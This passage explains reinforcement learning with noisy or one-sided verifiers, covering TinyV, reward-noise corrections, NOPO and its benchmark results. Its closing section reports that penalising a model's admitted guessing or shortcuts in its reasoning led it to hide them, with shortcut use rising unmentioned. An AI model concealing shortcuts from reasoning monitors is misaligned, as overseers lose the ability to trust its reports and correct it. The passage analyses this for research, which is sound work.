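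In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 mathematics responses that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these responses were right, which is not the same as the checker rejecting 38.5% of right answers. The most common causes of the mistaken rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

These mistakes also make some groups of responses look all wrong when they aren't. Early in one training run, the checker marked every response wrong for 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. Nearly a third of the groups that looked all wrong therefore contained a right answer.

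TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the responses that the rule-based checker rejects. It added about 6% to the computation needed for training and raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers had built from answers that are hard to check. On the other three, the model's average rose by only 0.2 points, though a second model's rose by 1.6. The checker was also known to make mistakes on the training problems, so the benefit on ordinary data may be smaller.

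### Correcting the update

If a and b are known, an algorithm can correct the rewards without a better verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces an observed reward r̃ with

(r̃ − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted response gets +1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. These rewards average to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. But once the algorithm subtracts a baseline, the correction only lengthens the step by a factor of 1/0.7, which Egashira and colleagues compare to changing the learning rate. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this factor, so the correction has to be applied after the rescaling.

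The forward correction restores the direction and needs only b. It gives accepted responses a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − b). With b = 0.2, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8, so right answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, because the rewards for accepted right answers cancel the mistaken penalties on rejected ones. Wrong answers average −(1 − a − b) for any a, so only they can have a nonzero average weight.

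Cai and colleagues estimate b during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when rejections depended on format. With real verifiers, they report gains of only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar approach to reward models, first estimating both error rates on a small labelled set. The method gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

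Neither method can repair a wrong answer key. If the key for the dose question lists an overdose of 500 mg, the verifier rejects every right answer and rewards every answer of 500 mg. Zhu and Kang tested this by using a model's own wrong answers as the key, and the forward correction failed even when they supplied the true error rates.

### When only failures can be trusted

Some checks can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that fails a test has a bug, while one that passes two tests may fail the third. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, train a model only on the failures that such checks catch. For a rejected response y, the loss of their method, NOPO, is

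(c/G) · (2/β) · log(1 + [π(y)/μ(y)]^β)

where μ is the starting model, G is the group size and c is the number of responses in the group that the check did not reject. The total is averaged over the group.

As in TOPR, each penalty shrinks as the response becomes less likely, but it shrinks much more slowly with the researchers' setting of β = 0.1. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the penalty keeps 75% of its strength, compared with 0.7% in TOPR.

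The factor c/G is the share of responses not yet refuted. In a group of 16, each penalty has a weight of 0.25 if the check rejects 12 responses and 0.75 if it rejects four. If it rejects all 16, the weight is zero, because the group has no unrefuted response to move probability toward.

At the start of training, NOPO's weights equal the penalties in Dr. GRPO, so NOPO begins as Dr. GRPO without the rewards. With NOPO, a check that rejects any dose above 100 mg acts as a crude graded penalty, because it rejects a dangerously high dose and accepts one that is slightly wrong. But it cannot teach the model to prefer 50 mg to 55 mg, since it accepts both.

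The researchers trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models on three sets of programming problems, using only the public tests. CodeContests, for example, averaged 1.9 public tests per problem, compared with 12 in the full set. For logic puzzles, the check covered the format and the permitted values but ignored the clues. For olympiad mathematics, the model itself looked for specific errors. The table gives the results for the smaller model, with the error rates measured before training.

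| Task | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accepted responses that were wrong | Share of wrong responses caught | NOPO's pass@16 minus GRPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% | +3.4 |
| TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% | +3.6 |
| Logic puzzles | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% | +5.0 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% | +0.9 |

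NOPO gained least where the check caught few errors. On olympiad mathematics, the larger model scored 0.5 points lower with NOPO than with GRPO.

The advantage also depends on the number of attempts. These are the smaller model's scores on CodeContests, judged by the full set of tests:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
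| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO was far better on the first attempt, even though it rewarded programs that merely passed the public tests. NOPO's lead at 512 attempts helps only if something can pick out the correct program, but the method is meant for tasks that lack a complete verifier.

In these experiments, the models were trained and tested on the same problems, although training never used the hidden tests. The gains carried over to new problems. On three other programming benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 23.7% at pass@16 before training on CodeContests, 23.3% after training with GRPO and 29.5% after training with NOPO. As in earlier work on training with wrong answers alone, long runs could become unstable, so the researchers kept the last checkpoint before entropy rose out of control.

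### Penalising the sign of a fault

A grader may recognise a fault only by a sign that the model can leave out. For example, if the grader penalises any response in which the model admits in its reasoning to guessing a dose, the model can avoid the penalty by working out the dose or by guessing without saying so.

Suppose the model works out the dose 60% of the time, guesses openly 30% of the time and guesses silently 10% of the time. If penalties cut open guesses to 10% and the other two behaviours increase proportionally, silent guesses rise to 13%. Total guessing falls from 40% to 23%, but the share of guesses that are silent rises from 25% to 56%.

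Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning reduced its open discussion of shortcuts by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
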